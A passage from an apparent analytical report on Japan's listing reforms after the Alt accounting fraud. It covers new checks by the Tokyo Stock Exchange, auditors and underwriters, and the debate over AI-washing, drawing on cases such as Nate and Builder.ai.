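The numbers are invented, but they show why limits on share sales deserve more attention than a bigger fine. Alt's fraud came out six months after its listing, and the exchange delisted it within eleven months of the listing. A one-year ban on selling would have left its executives holding nearly worthless shares. The drawback is that honest founders would have to wait too.

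Confiscating the proceeds is complicated because most of the money from Alt's offering was due to go to the company, and taking it back would have hurt creditors and investors. A court could confiscate what executives had made by selling their own shares, but that would recover nothing from an executive who had not sold.

JPX officials agreed that penalties mattered but doubted that the exchange could impose them. Hayase said that delisting mainly hurts investors. Ikeda, a senior manager in the listing department, pointed out that the exchange's contracts are with companies, so its rules do not bind executives directly. That is a good objection to fining executives under exchange rules but a weaker one to a listing ban, since the exchange already decides which companies to admit and could reject one run by a convicted fraudster.

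Several people at the meeting also worried about shrinking the market for new listings. One underwriter argued that heavier penalties would avoid this, because they fall only on the few who cheat, while extra checks burden every applicant. That is largely right, but underwriters and auditors have their own reason to prefer tougher sentences for executives, since extra checks would mean more work and expense for them.

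Another auditor thought that if rules were only tightened, new kinds of fraud would keep appearing, and that educating managers should come first. Education might help a founder who does not know which sales count as revenue, but it would probably have done little at Alt, which replaced an auditor that had raised the possibility of round-trip transactions.

According to 楊, Japanese law already allows up to ten years in prison for this offence, so Hioki's sentence of two and a half years was a quarter of the maximum. Raising the maximum would not by itself change the sentences courts give. If a court convicts Yonekura, his sentence will show better than Hioki's how severely Japan treats the person at the top. Ikeda also warned that changing the law on penalties could take a long time, and wanted the exchange to start with what it could do itself. But he said the exchange had held similar discussions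 after the FOI fraud in 2010.

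## New checks on listings and the debate over AI-washing, October 2025 to 2026

Underwriters and auditors at the October 2025 meeting wanted harsher punishment for executives, but they spent much of their two hours discussing how to get information about possible fraud to somebody who would act on it. Before Alt listed, an earlier auditor had raised the possibility of round-trip transactions, and people at several companies knew about them, but the listing went ahead.

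### Proposals and objections

Hayase, the listing examination manager, suggested that the exchange could interview the former auditor or lead underwriter whenever a company had replaced one in the past three years. A company and the firm it drops usually want to part quietly, and Hayase said that former firms often seemed to find his department's questions hard to answer. If the exchange announced that it would always interview them, those firms could say they had no choice but to answer.

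One auditor strongly supported the idea but explained why it would be difficult, according to JPX's minutes. An audit contract usually allows the auditor to talk to the exchange. Once the contract ends, the auditor needs the company's consent, which a company hiding something has little reason to give. A company preparing to list also tends to change auditors before the audit is finished, so the former firm may have only a suspicion, and voicing it could halt an honest company's listing. Another auditor said that small firms sometimes refuse a handover and the departing firm has to make them listen.

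The exchange was already receiving more than 100 tip-offs a year, and several of these exposed misconduct and stopped a listing. But tips often arrive after the exchange has approved a company, leaving little time to investigate before trading starts. An underwriter proposed publishing applications as soon as companies submit them, as Hong Kong does. Hayase saw significant challenges in this, but said no rule prevented it and some companies had begun doing it voluntarily. Early publication would mainly hurt companies whose applications fail or are withdrawn, because their customers and rivals would find out.

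The same underwriter wanted auditors to examine a company's internal controls before it lists. These are the procedures it uses to keep its accounts accurate, such as checking that it has delivered something before it records a sale. New companies can currently skip that audit for up to three years after listing. The audit might have helped with Alt, since an auditor would have had to ask how Alt confirmed that it had delivered a licence. But internal controls are least effective against the people who run them, and at Alt those people were among the accused. Hayase defended the exemption as a way to make listing more flexible and said he knew of no problems with it.

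Another suggestion was to require every company to change auditors between the two years audited for a listing. A second auditor would then examine each applicant, but Alt had already changed auditors, and the new one accepted its reported sales.

The exchange limited the deeper checks to companies with particular warning signs, to avoid discouraging honest founders from listing. The objections became more specific when it presented a draft at a meeting on 9 December. JPX's *IPO 連携会議 第５回 議事録* (2025), the minutes of that meeting, records an auditor's complaint that "agent" was too vague a word, since round trips can also run through wholesalers. An underwriter said many companies had never collected data on who bought from their resellers. Another underwriter had seen people on social media use the exchange's tip-off form for fun, and wanted the exchange to check a tip before passing it on.

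### What the three bodies adopted

| Date | Body | What it issued | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Tokyo Stock Exchange | Changes to its listing review | Mostly from January 2026 |
| 26 January 2026 | Japanese Institute of Certified Public Accountants | A notice to auditors and a plan for closer supervision | In stages, from January 2026 |
| 18 March 2026 | Japan Securities Dealers Association | A guideline for lead underwriters | Applications from April 2026 |

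On 27 March the three bodies listed their measures together in *新規上場時の会計不正事例を踏まえたIPO関係者の対応について* (2026). The measures did not include early publication of applications or audits of internal controls before listing. The bodies also left out tougher penalties, because the gatekeepers cannot change the law, though Hayase had mentioned penalties in the December draft to record how strongly the industry felt about them.

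Several of the measures follow Alt's scheme closely, and Hayase acknowledged in March that they focused mainly on its case.

If at least half of a company's sales or purchases go through agents, the exchange now asks about the main customers or suppliers behind them. Underwriters have a similar duty under the dealers' guideline, summarised in JPX's *IPO 連携会議 第６回 議事録* (2026). They must also ask how the company came to deal with any customer, supplier or contractor that accounts for 10% or more of the relevant total over the past three years. In both cases, underwriters contact the other firm directly if they think it necessary.

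Alt would have triggered the 50% rule, because about 90% of its 2023 sales were false sales through resellers. The rule also limits how much a similar company could inflate its sales without triggering it. If all of Alt's ¥395 million of real sales that year had been direct, it would have had to keep its false sales below ¥395 million to keep resellers under half of the total. It could then have reported less than ¥790 million in sales, instead of ¥4,112 million.

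A fraudster could still present the false customers as direct ones. But to fake 90% of sales with customers that each stayed under 10%, the company would need at least ten of them, and staff at any of those firms might reveal the fraud.

The checks are weakest once a company has crossed the threshold, because it can hand over a list of invented end customers, and the list is useful only if somebody phones them. Hayase told underwriters in December that he did not feel strongly that they had to interview customers, and one underwriter worried that customers would become guarded if the interviews were meant to look for fraud. The three bodies' joint list also omits the quickest check on Alt, which was to compare the licences it had sold with the accounts it had issued.

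The exchange and underwriters will now look at a company's advertising spending, which is how most of the money left Alt. One underwriter had told the October meeting that it was clearly unnatural for sales and costs to rise by nearly the same amount, especially when the extra cost was advertising or research. Alt's accounts showed this pattern. But the new check covers only advertising, so a company could move the money into research, as Alt seems to have done. The 10% rule for contractors may catch some of these payments.

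Under the exchange's December measures, a company that changed auditors while preparing to list must release the former firm from confidentiality. The exchange asks the company and the new auditor what happened, then checks their account against the former auditor's. It does not tell the company what it asked the former auditor or when. Underwriters will also question former auditors, and the institute revised its model contracts in March to make this easier.

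This is probably the most useful of the changes for a case like Alt's. Shido could already have asked its predecessor about the suspected round trips, but now the underwriter and the exchange must also try to find out themselves. They may not learn much. An auditor at the March meeting warned that a former firm's reports to the company might not spell out the first signs of fraud. The partner who knew the client may also have left, and the exchange accepts that it will sometimes have to proceed without an answer.

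Companies applying to list must show that staff can report misconduct to somebody independent of management, and that the report will not reach the person it is about. Since April 2026 they have also had to tell their staff about the exchange's own hotline. At Alt, an employee who reported the circular transactions to the president or finance chief would have been telling people later accused of running them.

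Secrecy also makes it harder to publicize the hotline for complaints about a listing. An underwriter said most of the companies they had handled had not told all their staff about the plan to list, so those companies could hardly advertise the hotline. The exchange will let a company tell fewer people about it if there is a good reason. The publicity is aimed at the applicant's own employees, although staff at Alt's agencies and resellers could have reported the loop too.

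### Auditing a company that sells AI

Japanese rules already require audit firms to use accountants with enough knowledge and experience of a listed client's business. Starting with its 2026 reviews, the institute will look particularly closely at the teams that firms assign to clients whose business involves AI or crypto-assets. In its slides, the institute adds that auditors do not necessarily know enough about new technology. It advises them not to simply accept management's claim that something is normal in the industry, and to ask an outside expert if necessary.

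This is sensible advice, but an AI expert would probably have added little at Alt. An auditor could have found the missing accounts without understanding language models. Knowing how software subscriptions work and which records they create would have been more useful.

The institute's notice sets out what auditors should watch for when they apply existing requirements, and adds no new ones. The institute had already sent members a notice about round trips in September 2022, while Alt's loop was running, so there is some reason to doubt how much another will achieve. Closer supervision may matter more. The institute planned to define more precisely what counts as a serious failure to deal with fraud risk, and to apply that definition to firms starting with its 2027 reviews. It is also considering stricter staffing rules for firms that audit listed companies, with an outline due by February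 2027 and a general meeting that July.

### Effects so far

There is little evidence yet of what the measures have done. On 23 March 2026 Hayase said that the exchange had not yet interviewed a former auditor under the new policy. The underwriters' guideline covers only companies that applied to list from April, and preparing to list takes two or three years, so most companies now coming to market chose their auditors and resellers before the measures existed.

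*｢形式よりも実態を深く検証｣EY新日本･藤原選パートナーが語る"オルツ後"のIPOに向けた監査･審査の現状* (小島, 2026) is an interview with Fujiwara, a partner at the audit firm EY ShinNihon. Fujiwara said that start-ups had become more alert to fraud and that auditors were putting more weight on whether a transaction really happened than on whether its paperwork was in order. More companies were also pausing their plans to list. Underwriters had feared that the market would shrink, but Fujiwara linked the pauses to scarce funding. Start-ups short of cash were spending it on staying in business and selling, and putting off hiring accountants. This is one auditor's impression, and EY ShinNihon helped to shape the reforms.

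Another of the exchange's reforms could encourage fraud. From 2030, the exchange plans to raise the market value that Growth Market companies must reach five years after listing to ¥10 billion. An auditor warned in December that companies nearing the deadline might be tempted to cheat. Ikeda replied that they would have honest alternatives, such as asking for more time or moving to another section of the exchange. Alt would have met the requirement at its 2024 share prices, which valued it at well above ¥10 billion.

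### What counts as AI-washing

The term "AI-washing" comes from "greenwashing", which means making a company look more environmentally friendly than it is. *AI Washing* (2026), from the International Trademark Association (INTA), uses the term for companies that overstate or misrepresent their use of AI in products and services. *Criminally Overhyped* (Hodge, 2026) also includes companies that exaggerate how far they have developed their AI.

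The US Securities and Exchange Commission settled two AI-washing cases in March 2024. Two investment advisers had made false and misleading statements about their use of AI and paid a combined $400,000 in penalties, according to A-Team Insight's *Global Regulators Turn Up Heat on Exaggerated AI Claims*.

The term AI-washing does not fit Alt well. AI Gijiroku did use AI to transcribe meetings, but Alt invented most of its customers. A strict reader might call some of Alt's benchmark claims AI-washing, though prosecutors charged the company over its sales figures.

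Investors in a young AI company often can't judge the technology, so they treat sales as evidence that it works. By inventing customers, Alt also misled them about how good its AI was, which is an argument for defining AI-washing more broadly. But the broader definition would cover almost any accounting fraud at an AI company, and the term would no longer help reviewers decide what to check.

Nate was an American shopping app that said its AI could complete purchases on any online shop. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. They alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors, many of them in the Philippines, had been placing the orders by hand. If the charges are right, Nate is an almost perfect case of AI-washing, because its users placed real orders and the lie was about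 whether software or people processed them.

Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, said that AI helped it build apps cheaply. It cut its estimate of 2024 sales from $220 million to about $55 million and entered insolvency proceedings in May 2025. Bloomberg then reported that Builder.ai and VerSe, an Indian technology company, had billed each other for similar amounts over several years to inflate their sales, which VerSe denied. Former employees told *The Pragmatic Engineer*, a technology newsletter, that a story popular online about 700 Indian engineers pretending to be Builder.ai's AI was untrue. The allegation about sales is much closer to the Alt case than to the Nate case.

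| Company | What was false, or allegedly false | A check that should catch it | A check that would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt | Most of the customers | Compare licences with user accounts, and call end customers | Test the product |
| Nate | The automation | Follow a sample of orders through the system, and look at payments to contractors | Ask users whether their orders arrived |
| Builder.ai | Sales to a business partner | Look for firms that are both customers and suppliers, and ask what each delivered | Test the product |

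The Builder.ai check would not have worked on Alt, because Alt paid one set of firms and received money from another.

Japan's new measures are much better suited to detecting frauds like those at Alt and Builder.ai than one like Nate's. A Japanese version of Nate could have honest accounts, no resellers and the same auditor throughout, and still be lying about its AI. A tip-off would be the most likely way to expose it, since hundreds of contractors would know they were doing the work credited to AI. An outside expert might also catch it, if the auditor asked for one.

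### A thin debate in Japan

Japanese regulators, lawyers and commentators have mostly treated the Alt case as accounting fraud and have said little about AI-washing. The Japan News' *Window Dressing by Startup* (2025), an editorial published after prosecutors charged the executives, called for stronger oversight and expressed concern about the damage to Japan's plans for nurturing new companies. Toyo Keizai's series on the case, *オルツの罪* ("Alt's crime"), asks why nobody saw through "simple" round-trip transactions. In it, 倉沢 argues that venture capital firms, too, must examine companies strictly before they list.

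At the October meeting, an auditor came closest to complaining about hype. The auditor saw a gap in several fraud cases, including Alt's, between the company's vision of the future and its strategy for getting there. In some of these cases the chief executive could not explain the strategy clearly, which the auditor thought should prompt longer interviews with management. Asking for a clear explanation is a good test for an AI start-up that promises digital copies of people but earns its money from meeting notes, though many honest founders would also do badly at it.

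Other Japanese work on AI and finance has concentrated on questions that have little to do with companies exaggerating their AI to raise money. The Financial Services Agency's *AI ディスカッションペーパー（第 1.1 版）* (2026) covers how financial firms can use AI soundly. In *AI時代の金融商品取引規制*, 安野 (2026) asks how securities law should treat AI agents that recommend investments and trade for customers.

Before the scandal, 角田 (2023), a Japanese lawyer at Nishimura & Asahi, summarised guidance on AI claims from the US Federal Trade Commission, which warned companies that it regularly acts against false or unsupported claims about what a product can do. 角田 thought the guidance was a useful starting point for describing AI products properly, but noted that the commission itself said it contained nothing new.

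Japan does not appear to have a rule specifically about AI claims, but its general laws cover some of them. Securities law punishes false statements about important matters in a company's filings, which could include lies about automation as well as sales. Consumer law bans advertising that makes a product look much better than it is. 若色 (2023) discusses a part of that law under which the authorities can demand evidence for a claim and treat it as misleading if the company has none. That power would be strong against a firm that could not demonstrate its AI. But consumer law protects consumers, and most of the money at stake in a case like Alt's comes from investors and businesses.

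On 22 October 2026, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission published a draft guideline with more specific rules on AI in advertising, partly because of concern about AI-washing, and invited comments until 11 November. *‘AI생성 의사’ 표시 없이 쓰면 거짓·과장 광고* (이, 2026) reports that the guideline sets out how to judge companies that call something an AI product when AI plays only a simple or supporting part. AI Gijiroku would probably have passed this test, since AI did the transcription.
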